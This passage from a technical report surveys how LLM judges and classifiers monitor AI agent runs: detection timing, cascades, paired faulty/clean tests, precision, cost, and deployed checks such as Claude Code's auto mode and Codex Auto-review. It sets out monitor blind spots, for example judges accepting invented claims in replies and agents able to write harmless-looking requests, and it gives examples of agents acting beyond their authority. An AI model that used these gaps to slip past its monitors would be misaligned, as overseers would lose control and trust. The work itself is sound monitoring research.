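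Early detection was rarer in longer runs. The judge's rate fell from 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.59 in runs of 9 to 14 and 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20. The rules' rate fell from 0.34 to 0.26 and 0.18. Some of this decline comes from how early detection is measured. If the violation begins at step 3 of a five-step run, any later flag falls within the window, but in a 20-step run a flag can come too late. Longer runs also tend to have more safe steps before the violation, and so more chances for a premature flag. The results therefore don't show that the judge assesses a given step less accurately in a longer run.

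The wording of the prompt mattered more than the lookback. With only the question "Is this step safe?", the judge's early detection rate was 0.38 and its false-alarm rate was 44.2%. With the full prompt, the rates were 0.59 and 36.4%. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first raised the early detection rate by only 0.02 and nearly tripled the response time.

### A cascade that kept the rules' mistakes

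The combined detector in the main test runs the rules first to save money. The rules give each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software flags steps that score 0.80 or above, passes those that score 0.40 or below, and sends only the rest to the language model.

The rules settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost of judging 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. But the cascade flagged 44.4% of safe runs, eight times as many as the judge alone. As in the strict mode of *OS-Sentinel*, the judge can't overrule a flag from the rules. It also can't catch violations that the rules pass with high confidence, and recall fell from 95.4% to 75.9%.

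Sending every flag from the rules to the judge would prevent many of the false alarms, but it would save less money than the original cascade and would still miss the violations that the rules let through. This judge is so cheap that even the original cascade saves only about 22 cents per 1,000 steps, far less than the cost of a person reviewing the extra alarms.

### When to continue, ask or stop

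A single "first unsafe step" leaves out some of what a live judge needs to know. The risk may be visible before the agent breaks a rule, and stopping the agent may still help afterwards. Gu and colleagues therefore mark three points in each unsafe run when they train and test their StepSafe guard:

- The **signal** is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The **boundary** is the step that breaks the rules.
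- The **last preventable step** is the latest point at which blocking the agent still prevents the harm.

Suppose a user asks the support agent to send a supplier a sales summary. The agent exports the full customer records for the supplier in step 4 (the signal), opens the file to anyone with the link in step 6 (the boundary), and emails the link in step 7 (the last preventable step). In the unchecked kettle refund, all three points occur at the payment.

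StepSafe can let an action proceed, ask for clarification or stop the agent. During training, its reward depends on the stage of the run:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
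| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the customer-data example, asking in step 4 gets a higher reward than stopping, since the supplier might have permission to see the records. By step 7, only stopping is rewarded. The training method compares several answers to the same partial run, so a mistake in step 7 does not count against a correct decision in step 2. It also gives safe and unsafe steps equal weight, because the many routine steps would otherwise dominate training. In a second kind of feedback, the model writes rules explaining its recurring false alarms, and these rules guide it on safe steps.

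The stages mainly affect timing. Compared with a simple reward for intervening or not, they raised the share of unsafe runs first stopped exactly at the boundary from 26.5% to 30.7%, while informedness barely changed (0.412 against 0.410).

The next table compares the finished guards with other judges. "In time" means at or before the last preventable step. Informedness uses recall at any point in the run.

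| Judge | Unsafe runs flagged in time | Safe runs flagged | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% | 0.64 |
| StepSafe, 8B | 78.3% | 25.2% | 0.54 |
| StepSafe, 4B | 72.4% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| StepGuard, 4B | 67.3% | 21.5% | 0.46 |

StepSafe does better than the other open guards, but two general models using its prompt do better still. The small guards may appeal to operators who need to run the judge on their own machines.

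A flag that counts as "in time" can still be too early. The 4B model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one action before it in 29.4%, and two or more actions before it in 19.5%. It also flags 20% of safe runs, so some of those early interventions may be false alarms that came before real harm. Gu and colleagues make the same point with 512 pairs of safe and unsafe training runs that are identical up to the boundary, so any alarm on the shared steps would also stop the safe run.

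A language model placed the three points and another model checked them, so errors that models share could affect both the training and the test. The paper's main check compares how often 14 judges flag an unsafe run at all with how often they flag it in time. The two figures usually differ by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that the labels are not too early. But the check can't detect labels that are too late, because the two figures would also match if every run's final step were labeled as its last preventable step.

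### Estimating risk from internal states

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labels only for complete runs, not for individual steps. A language model reads the run as it unfolds. After each step, a smaller network uses that model's internal values to estimate the probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe. Training this network pushes the estimate down at every step of a safe run and lets it rise gradually in an unsafe one. The system raises a warning when the estimate passes a threshold.

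In 47.5% of unsafe runs on ATBench, the version built on Qwen3-4B gave a warning before the run ended. Its scores for partial runs separated safe from unsafe ones much better than the best competing method's did (82.2 against 62.9, where 50 is chance). Warning before the end is a weak standard, because the harm may already have happened. The evaluation has no step labels, so it can't show how many warnings came in time.

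The paper also shows that a high early-warning rate can be misleading. Qwen3-4B, prompted as an ordinary judge, warned early in 53.7% of unsafe runs, but it separated safe from unsafe partial runs no better than chance. Another version of the system was trained with every step of an unsafe run labelled unsafe. Its early-warning rate reached 86.9%, but only 56.6% of its early warnings were correct, compared with 75.9% for the standard version of the same model.

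### How well people agree on the step

Delay can only be measured accurately if the first unsafe step is labelled correctly. Reviewers in *StepShield* agreed closely on where violations began (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), as did the MobileRisk annotators on the first unsafe step. These results are encouraging, but the *StepShield* reviewers were also the paper's authors, and a model had deliberately written the violation into each run at a chosen step. It may be harder to tell where mistakes begin in real logs.

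Three security engineers also read 100 unsafe *StepShield* runs one step at a time and flagged the first step that looked suspicious. Between 89% and 94% of their detections fell within the three-step window. The sample contained no safe runs, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the engineers would have raised.

*HINTBench* reports a lower kappa, 0.54, but it measures reviewers' agreement on whether to accept a run into the dataset, not on which steps were risky. The F1 of 89.6% that people achieved when locating risky steps is better evidence that the steps are recognisable, at least to trained readers and to within three messages.

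Clear rules about what to mark probably help annotators agree. In *OSWorld-Pro*, two people labelled each run independently, and their kappa was 0.94 on whether a step completed a subgoal. The guidelines say to mark completion only at the step that first fully achieves the subgoal. Kappa was lower, at 0.87, on whether a step made progress, which requires more judgement.

Safety labels need a similar rule. In the customer-data example, one annotator might choose the export, another the change of permissions and a third the email. Each choice is defensible, but the one used as the official label determines whether a judge appears early or late. Gu and colleagues consider the signal the most subjective of their three points because people disagree about when there is enough evidence. They measure timing mainly against the last preventable step, which depends on when the harm becomes irreversible.

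An evaluator could have two people mark the boundary and the last preventable step in a few dozen logs from the agent that the judge will monitor. If their answers often differ by two steps, a judge that is one step away from the label may not be wrong.

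## Testing a judge against faulty and clean runs

A judge can flag an unsafe run for reasons unrelated to what made it unsafe, and the flag still counts as a success when recall is calculated. To find out whether the fault caused the flag, an evaluator can show the judge the same run without the fault and see whether the verdict changes. Mohammadi built *trajectory-judge* around this comparison, and Han and colleagues used the same comparison for planned actions.

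### The test in five steps

1. Collect faulty runs or make them. Faults from the agent's own logs are the most realistic, but people have to find and label them. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, three annotators labelled each of 200 sampled cases. The alternative is to change one step of a correct run and repeat the later calls, so that the tool results fit the change. The evaluator then knows exactly where the fault is.
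2. Pair every faulty run with a clean version. For an injected fault this is the original run. For a fault from a real log, the evaluator can correct the faulty step. A few harmless edits, such as reordered arguments, show whether the judge reacts to editing in general.
3. Compare the two prompts that the judge would receive. If they are identical, no judge can detect the fault from them, so these pairs need a separate row in the results.
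4. Have the judge assess both versions in separate calls, and count its flags on each.
5. Estimate precision from the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of faulty runs expected in real use.

The main result of step 4 is paired discrimination:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the clean run flagged) / all pairs.

Suppose a judge assesses 50 pairs. It flags both runs in 20 pairs, only the faulty run in 15, only the clean run in 5 and neither in 10. Its recall is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 50%, so Δ, the difference between them, is 0.20. Δ is informedness calculated on matching runs. Ordinary informedness can be calculated from faulty runs of one kind and clean runs of another, which can make a judge look better than it is.

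### Faults that the final reply hides

Mohammadi's test uses a simulated support desk with seven tools. A fixed script replaces the agent, so every original run is correct. The 100 clean runs cover six situations, including full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee and orders that the shop has already refunded. The payment tool doesn't require an eligibility check, so a run can break the rules and still end with the right refund.

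A program then made 50 faulty runs of each of six types, which brought the total to 400. Five judges assessed them:

- a checker with eight fixed rules;
- Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and the final reply;
- the same model, shown the whole run and told to check each step;
- the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with the same step-checking prompt;
- a majority vote of three step-checking answers from the 14B model.

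The table compares the two ways of using a single answer from the 14B model. Δ covers the 251 faults whose originals were among the 100 clean runs.

| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply only: recall / Δ | Checking each step: recall / Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% / 0 | 100% / 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% / 0 | 100% / 1.00 |
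| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% / 0 | 100% / 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% / 0 | 100% / 1.00 |
| Stops early with a holding message | Yes | 100% / 0.66 | 96% / 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% / 0.16 | 18% / 0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same prompt for the faulty run as for the original and gave the same verdict. Its recall on these faults, 34% to 76%, therefore depended only on the situation in each run. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean refunds, 10 of the 16 clean runs about orders already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs. Recall looks high on the third and fourth faults because the program could add them only to runs where a refund was due.

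Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 33% would not have exposed the problem. For unauthorised amounts, this gives an informedness of 0.43, even though the judge had no way to detect that fault. Pairing the faulty and clean runs gives the correct value of zero.

The step-checking judge caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It did much worse on invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the log. The judge checked all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

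The test used four invented sentences. The judge flagged the one that offered a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. It did consider the reply, since 39 of its 41 written explanations for these misses discussed it, and at least 11 mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A separate prompt that compares every claim in the reply with the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

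The 8B model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99% and its F1 was 85%, about what a judge would get by flagging every run. It named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so a score for locating faults would also have failed to show that it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

Voting tripled the time per run, from about 10 to 30 seconds, without a measurable gain. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three answers flagged the run.

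The eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, repeated lookups and invented promises. Mohammadi later tried a ninth rule, which required calls to follow the exact order in the script. It caught every repeated lookup without a false alarm on the scripted runs. But when a language model played the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight had passed. If an evaluator writes a rule or a judge's prompt after seeing the test, it needs to be tested on new runs.

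### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two 14B judges differed in both their material and their instructions, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of the two. The test used the 400 runs plus 41 more clean originals, so that every faulty run had its clean original for comparison.

| Shown | Told to | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
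| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Whole run | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect faults outside the reply, whatever its instructions. The prompt in the third row told the judge to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, but the judge still flagged all 100 runs with a missing eligibility check or a wrong refund. It caught fewer of the subtler faults, flagging 32 of 50 lookups for invented products and 6 of 50 repeated order lookups.

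Even when an evaluator asks for a verdict on only one part of a run, such as the reply, the judge may base its answer on anything in the prompt.

Between the main test and this one, Mohammadi moved to a newer version of the software that runs the models. The model and the reply-only prompt stayed the same, but the judge's recall on the four hidden types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Its Δ was zero both times, so a team that tracked only recall would have seen a large decline in a judge that had never detected these faults. The step-checking judge kept its verdict on 392 of the 400 runs. An update can therefore affect some judges more than others, and the test is worth repeating after each one.

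### From test results to expected precision

Three quarters of the runs in this test are faulty, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in real use. If an operator instead judges 10,000 runs of which 5% are faulty, there are 500 faulty runs and 9,500 clean ones.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reply only | 307 | 3,135 | 9% |
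| 14B, checking each step | 428 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, with 3.62% false alarms | 428 | 344 | 55% |
| Majority of three answers | 422 | 95 | 82% |
| 8B, checking each step | 495 | 9,500 | 5% |

The third row is there because 100 clean runs are too few to show that a judge never raises false alarms. Even if the judge raises none in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.62%, and at that rate nearly half of its flags would be wrong. To be confident of at least 90% precision, the operator would need to show a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.5%, which takes about 735 clean runs without a false alarm.

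The calculation also assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as injected ones. Mohammadi used the 14B model as the agent in 60 runs, and the rule checker found faults in 13, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the second test. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a proper resolution, while the injected stops all ended with the same holding message.

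The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. All four runs repeated a call, so the flags may have been justified. If all four were false alarms, precision at a 5% fault rate would be only about 22%. The sample is small, but an evaluator could reasonably add a few dozen faults from the agent's own logs before relying on a figure based on injected faults.

### The same test on medical records

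*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the paired test to agents that read patient records and order drugs or tests in a simulated hospital system. The study uses 193 clean runs (137 from real agents, the rest scripted), 416 faulty versions and 60 harmless edits. The eight types of fault include the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a skipped laboratory test.

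Ghafouri required clean runs to pass a stricter checker as well as the grader from the benchmark that supplied the tasks, because that grader had passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. Among 587 unaltered agent runs that the grader had accepted, the stricter checker found nine in which the agent had never retrieved the test result it needed. An evaluator who treats every run that passes the benchmark's grader as clean will count some correct flags as false alarms.

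Six open-weight judges assessed every run with different amounts of evidence. The table gives their average results with the instruction to check each step.

| Shown besides the task and final answer | False alarms | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Tool calls and results | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Those and the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

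The tool results helped far more here than in ScopeJudge, where they added little for the best judge. The type of fault probably explains the difference. Unlike a judge that checks whether an agent stayed within the user's limits, a medical judge may have to check whether the potassium level the agent reported matches the one in the record, and only the tool result contains that number.

Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ on misreported values by 0.18. These faults were the hardest to detect even when judges were given the whole run, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run. In nine, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still labelled the run safe. A prompt that states what must count as a fault could therefore fix some misses.

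Medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B itself. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught.

For the strongest judge, Ghafouri projects a precision of 63% if 5% of runs are faulty and 25% if 1% are. The judge with the best Δ doesn't necessarily have the best precision. The smaller gpt-oss 20B had a Δ of only 0.69 and caught 71% of faults, but it flagged only about 1% of clean runs. At a 5% fault rate, roughly 80% of its flags would be correct. A hospital with few reviewers might prefer it if another safeguard caught the faults it missed.

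### Whether the judge flags the right step for the right reason

A paired test shows that the fault changed the verdict, but the judge's explanation may still be wrong. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators assessed judges' criticisms of single steps in runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. At each step, the judge saw only what the agent had seen so far and the agent's next output. The annotators read the whole run and gave each criticism one of three labels: right step and sound reason, right step but poor reason, or no error at that step.

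The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for all 1,131 criticisms.

| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step | Right step and sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

The paper's abstract reports scores of about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning for the strongest judge, slightly higher than any judge's totals support. Even for the two better judges, about three in ten correctly placed flags came with a poor explanation. An operator who sent those explanations back to the agent, or used them to decide what to repair, would often be acting on a wrong diagnosis.

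More reasoning made gpt-oss-120B much more accurate. Qwen3-235B was slightly more precise still, but it found only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for gpt-oss-120B at high effort. Annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so these figures don't include errors that all the judges missed.

Three annotators independently labelled an initial batch of 15 runs, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly high, but they could read the judge's argument before deciding, which may have swayed all three in the same direction. The judge's prompt counted inefficient steps as errors, so the results reflect the quality of the agent's work more than the agent's safety.

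A person took about 20 minutes to review a customer-service run and 30 to review a data-analysis run. At that pace, one person could check the flags on 100 customer-service runs in about 33 hours. Some kinds of fault need this checking more than others. On the 200 human-labelled cases in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, judges agreed well with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They did worse at judging whether it had followed instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

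### Adding harmless steps to test for length bias

A judge may also treat a longer run as a more careful one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing for this by adding redundant repeated steps to a copy of a correct run and asking the judge which version is better. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first option doesn't distort the result. The share of answers that favour the padded run measures length bias.

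KC gives results only for ordinary text, from one 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). With so few comparisons, the difference is suggestive at best.

There is some evidence of the same problem with agents. In the *Aligning Agents via Planning* benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless turns came before it. Wang and colleagues noticed both patterns by reading the judges' mistakes, but gave no measured rate for either.

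A safety judge usually assesses one run at a time, so the padding test needs a small change. An evaluator can add the same ten harmless lookups to both the faulty and the clean version of each run. If the judge then flags fewer runs of both kinds, the padding has made it more lenient; if it flags more of both, the padding has made it stricter. If only Δ falls, the judge has become worse at telling faulty runs from clean ones. The added steps must be harmless, since a repeated refund, for example, would create a new fault.

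### Judges that keep their own definition of unsafe

Some errors remain no matter how the evaluator divides the log. For example, a judge may apply the standard it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges classify users' requests to a chatbot under an ordinary safety policy and then two altered ones. The first altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The second classed every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm.

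On the multilingual test set, each altered policy should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy barely changed their accuracy under the ordinary policy. A good score under an ordinary policy is therefore weak evidence that the judge uses the policy.

The judges could understand the altered rules. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most also did well with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misjudged 15% to 45% of cases in which the request was harmful but unrelated to sport.

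A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how readily it followed a new policy, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately. These tests used single requests, and judges may behave differently with agent logs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on agent runs from R-Judge and ASSEBench and found that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes caused by repeating the same prompt. The judges reacted about as strongly to these rewrites as to real changes in the rules.

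The kettle refund can test whether a judge follows the operator's rules. One version of the system prompt requires an eligibility check before every refund, and another waives it for refunds under $100. An $80 refund without a check breaks the first policy but complies with the second, so the judge's verdict should change. A third version rewords the first policy and should produce the same verdict as the first. For rules like this, asking the judge "Did the agent make a required check before paying?" is probably more reliable than asking whether the run was safe.

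### Judges that disagree about severity

Operators often want to know how bad a fault is, so that people can review the worst runs first. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as judges on 2,904 coding-agent runs. It is an online post by the organisation's monitoring team, which builds such judges. An editing model inserted faults such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into real coding sessions, and each judge scored the whole run from 1 to 10 with a rubric for that kind of fault.

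The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the runs in nearly the same order as the reference scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). But judges that rank the runs similarly can use the scale very differently, as two of the examples show.

| What the agent did | Reference | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a full production process when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
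| Saved a website token that is public by design | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

If the operator sends every score of 7 or more to a reviewer, GPT-5.5's scores trigger a review in both cases and Opus's in neither. An operator who changes the judge therefore has to set the cut-off again, even if the new judge ranks runs just as well. Sonnet 4.6 identified the first violation but scored it 2, partly because the process had finished without errors. Apollo Research found that Claude models often discount violations in this way when the work looks local or internal.

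Instruction-following faults were the hardest for most judges to grade, and deletions were among the easiest. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repeated answers share the same bias. Ranking improved only slightly, from 0.90 for Opus alone to 0.92 for the best group of three, and Apollo Research chose that group using the same runs that produced the score.

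The reference scores came from several language models that were told what fault the editor had inserted. Apollo Research adjusted this process until the scores matched its staff's views in 99 of 100 cases, but a judge could still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. The published results also don't include recall or false-alarm rates.

A program can supply a more independent reference when the possible actions are known in advance. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses such a program to grade agent runs on a seven-level scale, and compares it with three language-model judges on 188 runs, half of them at the lowest level. The judges see which tools the agent used and whether each call succeeded, but not words such as "reversible" that would reveal the grade. One measure is the judge's level minus the program's, averaged over the runs. A judge that is consistently two levels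 too low needs a different cut-off, but if its errors go in both directions, it needs a better rubric or a replacement.

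## Combining levels of judgement within a budget

An operator who knows how well a judge works at each level still has to decide which levels to pay for. A judge can stop a transfer or a deletion only if it runs before the action. For an audit of finished runs, it makes sense to start with one call on the whole trajectory, provided the log is no longer than the ones used to test the judge.

Comparing agents requires the same judge and prompt for every agent, and enough runs to detect a difference between them. If one agent acts unsafely in 2% of runs and another in 3%, an evaluator needs about 3,800 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with a perfect judge. Money is often better spent on more runs, or on more human labels to correct the judge's errors, than on a second level of judging.

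The amount of context the judge needs depends on the kind of harm expected. The judge can detect an emailed password from one tool call and a contact list, but it needs the full history to detect a missing eligibility check. This difference in context has a large effect on cost.

### How many tokens each level reads

Suppose a run has 49 steps of 500 tokens each. One call on the whole trajectory reads 24,500 tokens. If the judge assesses every step with its full history, the first call reads 500 tokens, the next 1,000 and the last 24,500. The total is

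500 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 500 × (49 × 50 / 2) = 612,500 tokens,

or 25 times as many. For a run of *n* steps the ratio is (n + 1) / 2, so it grows with the length of the run.

Every call also repeats a header with the judge's instructions, the operator's rules and the user's request. The table assumes a header of 2,000 tokens. The last column applies a discount for repeated text, explained below.

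| What the judge assesses | Calls | Log tokens read | With headers | Cost in full-price tokens, if repeated text costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sampled steps | 1 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Whole trajectory | 1 | 24,500 | 26,500 | 26,500 |
| Chunks of up to 10 steps | 5 | 24,500 | 34,500 | 27,300 |
| Each step alone | 49 | 24,500 | 122,500 | 36,100 |
| Each step with the five before it | 49 | 139,500 | 237,500 | 144,350 |
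| Each step with all those before it | 49 | 612,500 | 710,500 | 94,900 |

Splitting a trajectory into non-overlapping chunks gives the judge little more to read than a single call, because only the header repeats. When the judge sees each step alone, headers make up 80% of the text it reads.

The discount comes from prompt caching, in which a provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. If a cached token costs a fraction *c* of the normal price, judging every step with its full history costs as much as 26,500 + 684,000*c* ordinary tokens. A lookback of five costs 134,000 + 103,500*c*. Caching saves less with the lookback because the window soon starts to drop its oldest step at every call, and from then on consecutive prompts begin with the same text only as far as the end of the header.

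The full history is therefore cheaper than a lookback of five when *c* is below about 0.19. Caching works only if the header comes first, the steps follow in order and the question about the current action comes last. The saving shrinks if the provider charges for storage or the agent pauses until the cache expires. Caching does not improve accuracy, so a judge that overlooks things in long logs will still overlook them.

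These counts leave out the judge's answers. If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning per verdict, 49 verdicts add 14,700 output tokens, which usually cost several times as much as input tokens. At the prices Caldwell and colleagues recorded in June 2026, judging 49 calls costs about 16 cents if GLM-5.2 is given the earlier calls, or 86 cents if Claude Opus 4.8 is given the full transcript.

### Sending flagged runs to a second judge

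A common way to save money is to have a cheap judge read everything and a better one read only what the first flags. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 runs are unsafe, that the first judge has 90% recall and a 6% false-alarm rate, and that the second has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The table assumes the two judges make independent errors.

| Rule | Unsafe runs flagged (of 1,000) | Safe runs flagged (of 99,000) | Recall | Precision |
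|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 900 | 5,940 | 90% | 13% |
| Second judge alone | 800 | 9,900 | 80% | 7% |
| Both must flag | 720 | 594 | 72% | 55% |
| Either flag suffices | 980 | 15,246 | 98% | 6% |

Requiring both judges to flag a run raises precision from 13% to 55%, even though the second judge alone is less precise than the first. The second judge reads only 6,840 runs. If it costs ten times as much per run as the first, the two stages together cost about 1.7 times as much as the first judge alone, compared with ten times for running the second judge on every run.

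Adding the second judge lowers recall, because it can't recover the 100 unsafe runs that the first judge missed, and it wrongly clears another 180 that the first judge flagged. An operator should therefore set the first judge's cut-off low enough to catch nearly all unsafe runs and use the second to remove the false alarms.

If a flag from either judge is enough, the system misses only 20 unsafe runs, but reviewers receive more than 16,000 runs to find 980 unsafe ones. The second judge also has to read every run the first did not flag. *OS-Sentinel*'s strict mode follows this rule, and *StepShield*'s cascade partly does. The rule makes sense when a miss would be extremely harmful and a flag leads to something minor, such as asking the agent to try again.

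### When both judges make the same mistake

Two judges rarely make independent errors. They may have been trained on similar data, and they often read the same log with the same facts missing. Some cases are also unclear to everyone, such as the calls on which the experts in ScopeJudge disagreed.

Suppose the second judge in the example wrongly confirms half of the safe runs that the first one flagged, instead of a tenth. Reviewers receive 2,970 false alarms instead of 594, and precision falls from 55% to 20%. If the second judge confirms all of those safe runs, precision is 11%, lower than with the first judge alone. In both cases, its false-alarm rate across all safe runs could still be 10%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the second judge on runs that the first one flagged.

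If both judges tend to miss the same unsafe runs, recall rises when both must flag a run and falls when either flag is enough. Requiring both flags can give recall as high as 80%, because the second judge catches more of the runs that the first catches. Accepting either flag can give recall as low as 90%, because the second judge may catch no unsafe runs that the first missed.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage classifier to approve or block actions in place of the user. The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports that, in one test, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, while the whole system had rates of 0.4% and 17%.

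The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Both stages use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the second call is mostly cached and takes little compute, but the second stage gets no new evidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The second stage may not correct that mistake by reasoning more about the same words.

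People and models can miss the same dangerous actions too. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one request for approval per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They stopped 6, so using both checks would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers working on their own code might be more careful than these testers.

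### Checks before an action runs

In deployed systems, much of the saving comes from deciding which actions need a judge. Auto mode lets the agent read files, search them, and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier judges all other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests and launching subagents, which are agents that take on part of the task.

Even a low error rate per action adds up over a run. If the classifier judged all 49 calls in a clean run and its errors were independent, the first stage alone would interrupt 99% of such runs at least once, and the two stages together would interrupt 18%. When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try a safer route. The system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

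By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command could destroy. These facts are short but can change the verdict. For example, sending code to a public repository may be a leak, while sending it to the team's private one is routine. Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks the developers had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

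Published error rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that deliberately varied the level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of 142 unsafe actions and blocked 20% of 111 safe ones. Some of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action it judges. An operator whose users give vague instructions on shared systems might see results closer to these than to a 17% miss rate.

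OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate model judges only the actions that would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The judge approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

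The judge considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved, and rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent did something harmful on its own initiative, such as weakening security settings or deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that harm done inside the sandbox never reaches the judge, and that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

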